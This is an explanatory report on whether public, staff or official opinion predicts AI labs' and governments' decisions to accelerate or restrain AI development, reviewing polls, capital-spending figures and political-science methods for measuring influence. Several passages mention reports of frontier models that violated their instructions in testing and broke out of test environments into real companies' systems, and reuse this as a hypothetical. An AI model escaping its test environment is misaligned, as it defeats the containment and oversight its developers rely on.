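# Whether public, staff or official opinion predicts decisions to speed up or restrain AI development

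## Who decides how fast AI is developed, and what would it mean for opinion to predict it?

In a poll of US adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, held between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). A month later, Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and Microsoft told investors how much they expected to spend that year on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment. Their forecasts totalled $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January, and they spent a record of over $210 billion in the third quarter alone (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026).

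Political scientists have long studied whether governments do what their citizens want. With AI the question is wider, because private companies make many of the decisions that set the speed of development, and the public has no vote on those. Suppose someone knew only what one group thought about AI: the public, the staff of AI companies, or government officials. That group's opinion predicts decisions if this person would have guessed better than chance which organisations were about to speed up and which were about to hold back. Another question is whether it would have been simpler to ask the few people with the authority to decide.

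The poll and the spending measure somewhat different things. Data centres run existing AI products as well as helping to build new ones. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that "We still have demand that exceeds supply", according to Chittum's (2026) *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Someone can dislike the speed of AI and still add to that demand. But the companies weren't planning for a slower year. Alphabet told investors to expect capital spending to rise "significantly" again in 2027, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, planned to raise its spending from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

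### The decisions that set the pace

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train it, a company runs huge amounts of text and other data through the program while an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the output. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The company usually releases the model later, either by opening it to customers through an app or a paid connection or by publishing the numbers for anyone to download. A pause is a halt in training or release, for a set time or until some condition is met. OpenAI announced such pauses for some of its training in 2026. It matters which activity stops, because a company that only holds back a release can keep training and end up with a more capable model that nobody outside has seen.

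Companies that train models at or near the most capable level go by the name of frontier labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. Their own choices and those of governments both affect the pace, and the formal authority sits in quite different places:

| Decision | Who formally takes it | An example of restraint | An example of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
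| Starting a training run | The lab's executives, who answer to a board of directors | Halting or shrinking a scheduled run | Bringing a run forward |
| Releasing a model | The same executives | Withholding a finished model that would sell | Dropping a planned waiting period |
| Buying computing power | Executives and boards of the labs and of their cloud suppliers | Cutting a plan that the company could have carried out | Enlarging the plan |
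| Passing a law | A legislature, usually with a president's or governor's signature | Capping the size of training runs | Repealing such a cap |
| Issuing an executive order | The president, subject to the courts | Telling agencies to slow permits for data centres | Telling them to hurry |
| Permitting a data centre | Usually a city or county government, with utilities and other regulators involved in the power supply | Refusing or postponing a project | Shortening the review |

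Formal authority can differ from practical power. President Donald Trump chose a voluntary partnership in which developers let US intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). The agencies may well influence a release, but the company still makes the decision. Investors can also help fund AI development without formal authority over it. Meta opened a share offering of about $35 billion in October 2026 and planned to sell up to $60 billion more once a new class of non-voting shares began trading, according to Portfolio.hu's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. Buyers of the non-voting shares help pay for Meta's computing power but get no formal say in how much of it Meta buys.

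The decisions also take effect at very different speeds. Executives can stop a training run in a day. Refusing a permit for a data centre may have no effect for years, because the data centres of the next few years are already under construction. Praveen Agrawal, who runs the Indian operations of the lender OakNorth, made this argument in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep*. He expected existing projects to keep model upgrades on track through 2028 and saw the larger risk in projects planned for later. That is one businessman's judgement, but long lead times make it plausible. Connecting a site to the electricity grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. So looking for weaker AI models in the months after a county turned down a data centre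 would not show whether the county had any influence.

### What counts as restraint

Restraint is a decision that delays, limits or stops capability development compared with the existing plan. Acceleration is a decision that hastens or expands development compared with that plan. The plan serves as a baseline so that two people working separately from public records can classify a decision the same way. They look for a dated statement of what an organisation intended (a spending forecast, a release date, the rules in force) and then for a dated decision that departs from it. They note the direction of the departure and check whether the organisation could have carried on as planned.

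In October 2026, Amazon repeated its spending forecast of $220 billion. By this definition, it neither accelerated nor held back that month, though it had accelerated earlier in the year when it raised the forecast from $200 billion. Meta raised the bottom of its range from $130 billion to $135 billion in October, which looks like a small acceleration, although the extra money may only cover higher prices. International Business Times noted that Meta attributed an earlier increase to "expectations for higher component pricing", and paying more for the same chips doesn't speed up development.

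Microsoft, by contrast, cut its forecast by $5 billion, to $170 billion. This shouldn't be coded as restraint, because Microsoft still wanted the capacity and Fitzgerald recorded that outside suppliers were late in delivering it. The size of the cut also depends on the baseline. Fitzgerald had Microsoft at $175 billion in July, while International Business Times mentioned earlier guidance of about $190 billion. A coder has to fix the baseline before looking at the outcome, because otherwise it is too easy to pick the one that gives the hoped-for result.

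Delays caused by poor performance fall outside the definition for the same reason. Suppose a lab postpones a release for three months to improve a new model that writes software worse than the previous one. The executives wanted to go faster. If such delays counted as restraint, the number of recorded cases would rise whenever the engineering went badly, and any group that had called for a slowdown would seem to have predicted it. Labs also have a motive to present these delays as caution, since "we are being careful" sounds better than "it isn't good enough yet". A company's own explanation therefore needs support from test results, internal documents or outside reviewers, and a case without any should be coded "unclear".

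Some failures are harder to classify. TVW mentioned reports of frontier models that violated their instructions during testing and in some cases broke out of their test environments and into the systems of real companies. Such a model performs badly in one sense, but customers might still pay for it. A lab shows restraint if it could have sold the model but held it back because of the danger.

A shortage of money also has to be distinguished from a decision to slow down. In November 2026, 52% of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey expected at least one of the very large data-centre operators to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. If companies cut spending because lenders had stopped lending, AI development would slow without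 anyone having chosen a slower pace. A company that could still borrow but cut spending to please its shareholders would be making a choice, but that would be evidence of investors' views on returns and little evidence of whether the public's worries had influenced the decision.

A spending decision counts from the date a company commits to it, even if the company pays later. By October 2026, Meta had committed itself to about $825 billion of future spending, Portfolio.hu reported. When it pays those bills, it will be carrying out decisions it has already made. A proposal counts only once someone with authority adopts it. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in June 2026 to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed safeguards. The bill went to committee and had not become law when NDTV wrote about it after the November elections, so it is evidence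 only of what some officials wanted. The executive order that Trump issued to ease federal permits for data centres was a decision, and a coder would mark it as acceleration.

Under this definition, a company can count as restrained just because its plans were ambitious. A company that planned to triple its computing power but only doubled it would count as restrained, while a rival that never planned to grow would count as neither restrained nor sped up. Coders should therefore record the level of activity as well as the change.

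### Pace and use

Decisions about pace concern how capable AI systems become and how soon, while decisions about use concern what people may do with existing systems, such as whether a lab sells to the military or a school lets pupils work with a chatbot. A lab can turn down a military contract and start a larger training run in the same week. The two kinds of decision affect each other, since revenue from use pays for more computing power, but this report classifies each decision by whether it directly limits or expands pace or use.

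Polls often don't separate the development of AI from its use. The question in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* was about the use of AI, and 6 in 10 registered voters said it was moving too quickly. That is close to the AP-NORC figure on development, which suggests that many people don't distinguish between the two when they answer. The interviews in the Los Angeles Times report give the same impression. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worried about driverless trucks taking his job. Kelly Opp, a retirement-age Republican in New Mexico, feared that people would overuse AI and lose personal contact, but said that the speed "doesn't really bother me". The 64% probably includes many people who mainly object to particular uses of AI and might not care when the next training run happens.

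### Four groups that overlap

The first group is the general public, whose views are measured mostly by polls of adults or registered voters. The second is lab employees, whose views on their company's direction, including those they keep to themselves, can be called staff sentiment. The third is officials, which includes elected politicians, civil servants and the scientists who advise them. The fourth group is much smaller. It is the people with formal authority over the decision in question, such as a lab's chief executive and directors, a president, or the members of a county board.

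These groups overlap, since chief executives are also employees and ministers are also officials. If a study counted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the staff, "staff views" would help to predict Anthropic's decisions simply because one of the staff had made them. Studies should therefore classify people by their role in each decision. Trump has formal authority over an executive order but not over when OpenAI starts a training run. A senator helps to decide a law but doesn't decide whether the president signs an order, so the senator's view of the order counts only as opinion.

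The people with formal authority don't agree with each other, and some have changed what they say. In 2023 a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 72% of US voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who saw in the poll "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". The Los Angeles Times reported that by October 2026 some leaders of the frontier labs were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while Trump opposed one because he feared that China would gain an advantage. A chief executive can sincerely want every lab to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. So the stated preferences of the people in charge can also mislead a forecaster, unless it is clear whether they mean their own company or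 the whole industry.

### Matching, predicting and causing

Suppose a lab's executives postpone a training run in October 2026, and most Americans had just told pollsters they wanted this. This is an example of congruence, which means that a decision matches what a majority of some group wants, whatever the cause.

Opinion predicted the decision only if knowing the polls would have improved a forecast of it. The probability of restraint would have to be different when a majority says AI is moving too fast than when no majority does. But the size of that majority hardly varies. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of US adults held this view in February 2026. YouGov (2026) found 65% at the turn of June, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. The three results are close, although the questions weren't identical. Pew offered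 a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. A forecaster who relied on these polls would have thought restraint just as likely in October as in February, and during those months the four big spenders raised their combined forecast by about $80 billion.

National polls on pace therefore can't predict when a lab will slow down. They could still help if opinion differed between places or groups and decisions differed along with it. The evidence on group differences is weaker, because the polls conflict. AP-NORC found that only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, while YouGov had put the figure at 66% four months earlier. The polls also disagree about age. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, whereas Fox News found voters of 65 and over more likely than those under 30 to say things were moving too fast.

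A majority can also stay the same size while the issue's salience, or how much it matters to people when they vote or act, changes. Theusch had a clear view about AI but said there was nothing he could do to control it. If people like him began to choose candidates based on the issue, politicians would have a new reason to act even if the 64% did not change. People may also agree on how fast AI should develop but not on what to do about it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) described a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, with little agreement about who should regulate AI.

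Causation further requires that the executives would have gone ahead with the run if the public had been content. Political scientists usually look for a form of causation called responsiveness, in which a group's views change and decisions then change because of it. But suppose that the lab's model had broken out of a test environment in September. The executives put off the run because of the incident, and news of it also alarmed the public. Opinion and the decision would then move together because the incident was a common cause of both.

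In that case, opinion can still predict the decision without causing it. Employees may hear about the incident weeks before anyone else, so their unease would give early warning of a delay they did nothing to cause. Opinion can also affect decisions without predicting them. A wary public might keep executives from proposing their boldest plans, but because the wariness never lifts, researchers would see no change in the polls that revealed its effect. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare what each group asked for with what it got, or use documents and testimony to reconstruct how the decision was made.

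## How can anyone tell whose views a decision followed?

James March, an American social scientist, wrote in 1955 that influence had no obvious unit of measurement and that researchers could seldom even rank people by how much of it they had. Dür (2008) repeated the complaint in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, but also warned against exaggerating the difficulty. Researchers have several methods, but each tends to go wrong in its own way, so a claim that "the public gets what it wants" or "the companies run everything" may reflect the method as much as the facts.

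### Counting matches

The simplest method is to take proposals that pollsters have asked the public about and count how often the government or company did what the majority wanted. The share of matches is called the congruence rate. This method requires only polls and a record of decisions, but both can be hard to interpret. The wording of a question can change the majority. Bartels (2023) noted in *Measuring Political Inequality* that Americans view government spending on "welfare" much less favorably than spending on "assistance to the poor". It can also be unclear whether a decision counts as a match. For example, if most people want AI to slow down and a lab delays one release by two weeks, researchers may disagree about whether the lab did what the majority wanted.

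Even with perfect data, a high congruence rate can mislead. Suppose the public and an elite group, such as business leaders, agreed on 80 of 100 proposals and disagreed on the other 20.

| | Proposals | Outcome matched the public | Outcome matched the elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and elite agreed | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Public and elite disagreed | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 74 |

Congruence rates of 66% for the public and 74% for the elite don't show that decision-makers followed the public, because 60 of the public's 66 matches came from proposals on which the elite wanted the same thing. If decision-makers had ignored public opinion and done what the elite wanted three times out of four, they would have sided with the elite on 15 of the 20 disputed proposals and with the public on 5. The public's congruence rate would still have been 65%. Bartels notes that this is commonly called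 "democracy by coincidence".

Policy can also match middle-income Americans' views by coincidence. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns looked at issues on which wealthy and middle-income Americans differed and found that policy ended up about where it would have been if policymakers had followed the middle-income group and ignored the wealthy.

The 20 disagreements are more informative. In those cases, congruence is 30% for the public and 70% for the elite, but 20 cases are too few to rule out chance. The 95% confidence interval for the elite's win rate, which is the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 48% to 85%. That range includes the 50% expected from a coin toss, and a fair coin lands heads at least 14 times in 20 tosses about 6% of the time. If the elite had won 35 of 50 disagreements, also 70%, the interval would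 have been about 56% to 81%, and the researcher could have ruled out a coin toss.

Failing to rule out that two groups win equally often when they disagree doesn't show that they are equally powerful. *When Do the Rich Win* found that rich and middle-income Americans agreed more than 90% of the time and that the rich won 53% of the disputes. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, who wrote the paper, took this as reassuring. Bartels objected that restricting the analysis to 185 disputed proposals, out of 1,779, had made the uncertainty of the key estimates four or five times larger, and that the result was so imprecise that it was "simply uninformative".

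He also objected to looking only at which side had the majority. If a policy passes with 80% support in one group and 51% in another, both majorities have won, but a much larger share of the first group got what they wanted.

### Comparing several groups at once

A regression uses the strength of each group's support as well as which side it took. For one group, the usual form is:

Policy = α + β × Preferences + e

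Policy is the outcome, for instance 1 if the government adopted a proposal and 0 if it didn't. Preferences is the percentage of the group in favour. β is how much more likely adoption becomes as support rises, α is the starting level, and e is everything else that affects the outcome. Many studies call β "responsiveness", but it is only an association, not evidence that opinion caused the decision, unless the researcher has accounted for the other causes.

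With two groups, the researcher adds a second β:

Policy = α + β₁ × Public + β₂ × Elite + e

Now β₁ comes from comparing proposals that the elite liked equally but the public liked to different degrees. Gilens and Page used a model of this kind in *Testing Theories of American Politics* to claim that economic elites had independent influence and average citizens had little or none. Bashir (2015) pointed out in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that this is a claim about causes. Gilens and Page did not argue that outcomes matched the wishes of the wealthy much more often than those of average citizens, and in their data the two groups mostly wanted the same things.

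That similarity makes the two β's hard to separate. In those data, the preferences of middle-income and affluent Americans had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact proportion. By the standard formula for a two-group regression, a researcher would need between eight and nine times as many proposals to get the same precision as with uncorrelated preferences. Bartels stressed that the overlap makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, and that the remedy is more data. Running a separate regression for each group is worse, because each group's estimate then includes some of the other groups' influence.

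To deal with the overlap, some researchers have kept only the proposals on which the groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) shows that this can mislead. In the American data, proposals that the rich liked much more than the poor did had a better chance of adoption at any given level of support. Because of how the researchers had selected them, those proposals also tended to have low support among the poor. As a result, many proposals with little support among the poor passed, while many with a lot of their support failed. Combining the proposals the rich liked much more with those the poor liked much more therefore produced a case of Simpson's paradox, hiding the fact that within each kind, more support among the poor went with more adoption.

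Enns then generated 1,000 artificial data sets in which the preferences of rich and poor had exactly the same weight, 0.164 each. The usual analysis of these data gave a typical weight of about zero for the poor and 0.49 for the rich, very close to the results from the real data. The simulation did include the extra chance of adoption for proposals that the rich liked more than the poor did. A sceptic could call that extra chance a form of elite influence, and Enns found the evidence on this inconclusive. His result therefore leaves open whether rich and poor have equal influence, but it does show that a set of disputed proposals isn't a neutral sample. The same caution applies to the 20 disagreements in the example above.

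A regression also has to include the right causes. Bartels described a study of 21 wealthy democracies in which the middle class seemed to decide how much governments redistributed. When the researchers added a measure of which parties had been in government, that apparent influence disappeared. The decision-makers' own preferences explained the result, and analysts rarely have good measures of those preferences.

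The "affluent" respondents in the American data had a family income of about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compared to the combined income of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. We can't use these respondents' answers to learn the views of the few executives who authorise large AI training runs.

### Why a steady majority explains so little

National polls on the pace of AI hardly moved in 2026, and a regression can't estimate the effect of a predictor that doesn't change. If Preferences is 64% every month, whether or not a lab pauses, any value of β fits equally well if you adjust α to compensate.

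A national poll also can't explain why one American lab pauses and its rival doesn't, because the same poll applies to both. If labs paused after a poll showing 65% but not after one showing 63%, the pattern would almost certainly be luck, because differences that small may come from sampling.

A lasting majority may still make every lab somewhat more cautious, but because all the labs face the same majority, it doesn't help predict which of them will speed up or hold back. To measure its effect, a researcher would have to compare places or technologies where opinion differs, and account for their other differences. Within one country, salience and the views of one company's staff are more promising predictors, because they can change.

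### Which moved first?

If opinion and decisions both change over time, a researcher can check which tends to change first. The standard method is the Granger test. The researcher forecasts this year's policy from previous years' policy, then adds last year's opinion and sees whether the forecast improves. She then runs the test in reverse to see whether past policy helps to forecast opinion.

Telling whose views a decision followed requires a long series of polls that repeat the same question, and few exist. Bartels criticised studies that tried to separate the influence of several groups using 15 to 33 annual observations, from periods when both opinion and spending changed slowly. The comparable series of polls on AI development is even shorter.

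Even a clear result can mislead if the decision shaped opinion. *Why Welfare States Persist*, a study that Bartels discussed, found that countries whose citizens wanted more from government spent more on welfare. But perhaps people who grew up with a generous welfare state had come to expect one. With AI, leaders can shape opinion on purpose. Suppose a chief executive privately decides to slow down, then spends the spring warning the public about the danger. Polls show rising concern in June, and the lab announces a pause in July. A researcher who knew only the dates of the polls and the announcement would wrongly conclude that opinion changed before the decision was made.

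A common cause can make opinion and policy move together. When a foreign threat grows, citizens want more spent on defence and governments spend more, even if ministers never look at a poll. Bartels gave this as an example of a spurious correlation. When the suspected common cause is a safety incident at an AI lab, the best check is to find labs where an incident did not alarm staff, or where staff became alarmed without an incident.

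Leaders may also act on a reaction that hasn't happened yet. *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy* described how elected officials keep voters' "real or imagined" preferences in mind when they choose policies, so that citizens can have influence without ever contacting them. A lab might likewise cancel a launch because its executives expect an outcry. The outcry then never happens, the polls don't move, and any test that looks for a change in opinion before the decision finds none. If the executives misjudged the public, they acted on a mistaken idea of public opinion, which polls of the public don't measure.

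### What each side asked for and what it got

When there are too few cases for statistics, researchers can look more closely at each one. In a method called preference attainment, they place each group's position and the final decision on a scale and measure the distance between them. One study of EU lawmaking compared a group's distance from a ministry's first position with its distance from the ministry's final position. If the distance shrank, the group had gained something.

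For example, a company might want a law at 10 on a scale where 0 means no limits on AI training and 100 means a complete ban. If the government's draft law is at 70 and the final law is at 40, the company has gained 30 points, because the law has moved from 60 points away from its position to 30. But if the law had failed, there would have been no limits, which is only 10 points from the company's position. Compared with that outcome, the company lost 20 points. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success differ depending on whether researchers take this fallback outcome into account.

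Preference attainment works even when the lobbying was secret, since any influence should show up in the result. But judging influence by the result tends to overestimate it. A group can get what it wants because the public agreed, another group fought for it, or the decision-makers had wanted it all along. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how often groups get their way without actively lobbying, since most studies cover only issues on which a group lobbied.

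Measuring influence by the distance between a group's stated position and the outcome also assigns little influence to groups that ask for a lot. Dür described an analysis of the 1992 climate convention that assigned the United States much less influence than the EU or Japan, perhaps because the method measures how close a country was to the outcome rather than how far it moved the outcome. A lab that demands no rules and gets weak ones could likewise appear to have lost. Its stated demand may also be a bargaining position. Averages can mislead too, because a group that wins on only 20% of issues may have won on every issue it cared about.

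Process tracing, by contrast, aims to establish how the decision came about by reconstructing each step from documents and interviews: what a group wanted, whom it reached, how those people responded, and what changed as a result. To trace a pause at a lab, a researcher would need dated plans, board minutes, internal messages and interviews with people on different sides. If the executives drafted the pause before the staff petition arrived, the petition didn't cause the draft.

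Dür thought that process tracing tends to underestimate influence, because researchers seldom find evidence for every step and may conclude that a cause was absent when only the document is missing. Interviews don't fully solve this, because lobbyists like to claim credit and decision-makers like to deny that they were pressured. A chief executive may prefer to attribute a decision to a safety problem, even if the real reason was that engineers threatened to quit.

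The amount of visible activity is also a poor guide to influence. A group may stay quiet because decision-makers have already given it what it wanted, so the number of signatures on a staff letter doesn't measure what the letter achieved.

Dür recommended combining methods because one tends to find too little influence and the other too much. He admitted that this doesn't settle what to do when the methods disagree. A researcher studying AI decisions might reasonably give more weight to documents written before a decision than to later statements, because people had less reason to write the earlier documents for posterity.

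### Who has power in the first place?

All of these methods require the researcher to know whose preferences to compare. In the 1950s and early 1960s, American scholars disagreed about how to find out. The sociologist C. Wright Mills looked at who held the top posts and concluded that the leaders of government, big business and the military formed a "power elite". The sociologist Floyd Hunter asked well-placed people in Atlanta whom they considered powerful. The political scientist Robert Dahl studied actual decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, and recorded who had successfully proposed or blocked something. In *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, Domhoff summarized these methods as "who sits", "who stands out" and "who wins".

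The easiest method is to look at who holds formal positions, since most organisations publish who their leaders are. But a list of leaders can include people who don't use their power and omit influential people who hold no position, such as an outside investor whose calls a lab's chief executive always takes.

Reputation can reveal such people, but it may also reflect gossip. Hunter later applied his method to the whole country. He asked national associations to name five leaders each and, after several rounds of interviews, arrived at between 100 and 200 men. Hoffmann-Lange (2018), in *Methods of Elite Identification*, found his account of how he compiled the lists "shaky, to say the least". She also doubted that anyone outside a policy area knows who matters in it. Reputations can also contradict each other. Dür reported that campaign groups and business lobbyists working on European trade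 policy each complained about the other side's influence.

Dahl had the advantage of looking at what people did. Of the 50 top leaders he identified, 27 had influenced only one decision and just three had prevailed in more than one policy area, so he concluded that influence in New Haven was specialised. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, he complained that his rivals' theory of a hidden elite could be stated in a form that was "virtually impossible to disprove". If the supposed rulers lose a vote, a believer can answer that the real rulers are someone else.

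Different methods sometimes give the same result. Domhoff pointed to a study of Dallas in which all three methods led to the same conclusion, although Dahl's supporters replied that Southern cities were unusual. The sociologist John Scott thought researchers should start with the organisations and their top posts and then add the other evidence, because nobody can understand a decision without knowing the structure in which people made it.

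Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made a more serious objection to Dahl's method in 1962. As Hoffmann-Lange explains, the method covers only issues that reach a decision, and powerful people can keep an issue from getting that far. Counting matches has the same weakness. In the example of 100 proposals, the elite might have kept another 30 off the agenda, all popular with the public. The researcher's figures for the original 100 would still be correct, but including the other 30 would lower the public's congruence rate from 66% to 51% and raise the elite's share of wins in disagreements from 70% to 88%.

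But nobody can assume there were 30 missing proposals without some evidence of them, such as a bill that a committee chair refused to schedule or a staff request that never reached the board. Otherwise, the argument becomes as hard to disprove as the one Dahl complained about. If a lab's directors have never discussed cancelling the next training run, their voting record won't show that the people who wanted to cancel it lost.

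### Scoring a forecast

Someone who only wants to know whether opinion predicts decisions can skip many of these arguments about causes and test the forecasts directly. The test starts with the base rate, which is how often the event happens overall. Suppose we follow five labs for twelve months, or 60 "lab-months", and a training pause begins in three of those lab-months. The base rate is then 5%, and a forecaster who always says "no pause" will be right 95% of the time without predicting any of the pauses.

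The Brier score is a better measure. For each lab-month, take the probability that the forecaster gave to a pause, subtract 1 if there was a pause or 0 if there wasn't, and square the result. The score is the average over all the lab-months, and lower is better. Now suppose that staff raised the alarm shortly before six of the 60 lab-months, and that two of the three pauses fell in those six. Four forecasters would have scored as follows:

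| Forecast of a pause | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 64% every time, copied from the national poll | 0.3956 |
| 0% every time | 0.0500 |
| 5% every time, the base rate | 0.0475 |
| 30% after a staff alarm, 2% otherwise | 0.0387 |

Few people would read a 64% majority as a 64% chance of a pause, but taking it as a sign that a slowdown is coming is a milder version of the same mistake. The forecaster who listened to the staff did best, with a score nearly a fifth lower than the base rate's. But if one of those two pauses had come without a staff alarm, that score would have been 0.0480, slightly worse than the base rate's.

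Real cases are at least as difficult. Labs have rarely paused, and when one incident leads to several announcements, they are closer to one case than to several. The forecaster has to take the base rate from an earlier period, since nobody knows in January how many pauses the year will bring. The calculation also has to include months without a pause, because it is easy to remember the time when staff protested and the company stopped, and to forget the times when it carried on despite protests.

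### Three questions to put to the evidence

Three checks help show whose views an AI decision followed. The first is whether the group's view differed from that of the people in charge, because if both wanted the same thing, the case can't show whose view counted. The second is whether the group's view came before the decision-makers made up their minds, not just before they announced the decision. The third is whether the decision then followed the group's view, judged against a plan the organisation had already written down.

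Suppose a lab's executives plan in January to release a model in March. In a staff survey that January, most employees want to wait, and in February the executives move the release to June. Staff disagreed with the original plan and the executives later did what staff wanted, so the case counts in favour of staff opinion as a predictor. If tests in late January had shown the model breaking out of its test environment, the case would still count, but the tests alone might have changed the executives' minds. Only documents or testimony could settle whether they did. If the executives had wanted to delay from the start, the survey would have matched their decision but given a forecaster no information beyond what the executives could have provided.

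## Do governments follow public opinion on other issues?

Political scientists have compared public opinion with policy on issues as different as abortion, trade and missile production. Some conclude that governments usually follow public opinion and others that they hardly follow it at all, but these researchers were often comparing different things. Researchers who track national opinion over time tend to find that policy moves with it. Researchers who split the public by income often conclude that governments mainly follow the better-off, although other scholars dispute this.

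### What happens after opinion changes

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, used questions that American pollsters had repeated between 1935 and 1979. They found 357 significant shifts in opinion, generally of six percentage points or more, and checked whether policy had moved the same way by a year after the later poll. Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and Influence*, illustrated the approach with the example of whether the space budget falls when support for spending on space exploration falls.

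Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 153 cases and in the opposite direction in 78. It didn't change in another 120, and six were unclear. The often-quoted success rate of two-thirds counts only the 231 cases in which policy changed. Someone who had just seen opinion shift wouldn't have known whether policy was about to change, so the success rate for them was 43%, or 153 of all 357 cases.

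Policy changes went the same way as opinion about nine times in ten when opinion had moved by 20 points or more, but little more than half the time, which is close to chance, when it had moved by only six or seven. Agreement was also stronger on salient issues and when the new opinion lasted. Page and Shapiro presented evidence that opinion was often a proximate cause of policy and affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against assuming that governments always respond this way. Polls on the pace of AI have not yet shown a shift large enough to qualify for their study, since a move from 63% to 65% is far too small.

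### Demand as a thermostat

Opinion can also change because policy did. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien built a model of this in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off once it has warmed up. In the model, citizens ask for more of a policy when they have less than they want, and stop asking once the government has supplied it:

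Rₜ = P*ₜ − Pₜ

P*ₜ is the amount of policy the public would ideally like in year t, Pₜ is the amount it gets, and Rₜ is the difference, which Wlezien called the relative preference. Pollsters usually measure R, because few people could name their ideal defence budget but most can say whether the current one is too small. Two further equations describe how each side reacts to the other:

ΔPₜ = ρ + γ₁Rₜ₋₁ + γ₂Gₜ₋₁ + μₜ

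Rₜ = α + β₁Pₜ + β₂Wₜ + εₜ

In the upper equation, ΔPₜ is the change in policy since the previous year, and γ₁ is how strongly the government responds to last year's demand. G is the party in power, γ₂ is its effect, ρ is any steady drift, and μ is everything else. In the lower equation, W is outside events that change what people want, such as a growing foreign threat, and β₂ is their effect. α is a constant and ε is the remainder. If people notice what the government has done, β₁ is negative, because higher spending reduces demand for more.

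Suppose the public wants a defence budget of $100 billion and the government spends $80 billion, so R is 20. If γ₁ is 0.5 and nothing else changes, the government adds $10 billion the next year. R falls to 10, so the following increase is $5 billion. Something like this happened in the United States around 1980. More than half of Americans said the country spent too little on defence. Congress and two presidents raised the budget, and by 1982 fewer than a third still thought so. A researcher with only the 1982 poll and budget would have seen high spending and little public demand for more, and might have wrongly concluded that the government had ignored the public.

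"AI is developing too fast" is also a relative preference, because it compares the actual pace with the pace people want. The largest companies expanded their plans during 2026, so if people had noticed the change and still wanted the same pace as before, the share saying "too fast" should have risen, but it stayed the same. People may have grown used to a faster pace, or they may not see how fast companies train new models, in which case their answers can't be used to detect changes in pace. Wlezien's model also assumes that the government controls the policy, but private companies control much of the pace of AI development.

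### Whose opinion counts

In 2014, Gilens and Page published the most famous challenge to the idea that policy follows public opinion. They started with survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. They dropped questions without data on respondents' income, as well as those about constitutional amendments, Supreme Court rulings and changes that the government had only partly made, which left 1,779 proposals. Research assistants then searched news reports, government data and congressional records to find out whether each change happened within four years.

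Surveys used different income brackets, so for each question Gilens fitted a curve relating income to support and read off the estimated support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The 50th percentile stood for average citizens. The 90th, a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, stood for economic elites. To measure interest groups, he recorded the positions of lobbies with a reputation for power, plus ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying, and combined them like this:

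Net alignment = ln(strongly for + ½ × somewhat for + 1) − ln(strongly against + ½ × somewhat against + 1)

The logarithms make each additional ally count for less than the one before. The authors then tested each group's association with policy, first alone and then together with the others. All three measures run from 0 to 1, so the weights are roughly comparable:

| Group | Weight when tested alone | Weight when tested together |
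|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The estimated influence of average citizens almost disappeared. With affluent citizens and interest groups held at neutral, the estimated chance of adoption was about 30% whether few or most average citizens favoured the proposal. The chance rose from about 18% when one in five affluent citizens were in favour to about 45% when four in five were. It rose from 16% when five interest groups were strongly opposed and none were in favour to 47% when interest groups strongly supported the proposal.

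Interest groups didn't represent the average citizen's views either. Across the proposals, the positions of business groups had a slight negative correlation with average opinion, at −0.10. The correlation for groups with a mass membership, such as unions, was slightly positive, at 0.12. Individual groups of the two kinds appeared about equally influential, but business had more total influence, mainly because more of its groups took part.

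Together, the preferences of average citizens, elites and interest groups explained only 7.4% of the variation in policy outcomes. Bashir pointed out that swapping the weights for average citizens (0.03) and elites (0.76) would still predict almost the same number of policy changes. Gilens and Page thought that better measures of elites and interest groups would explain more, but acknowledged that other causes or idiosyncrasy might account for the rest.

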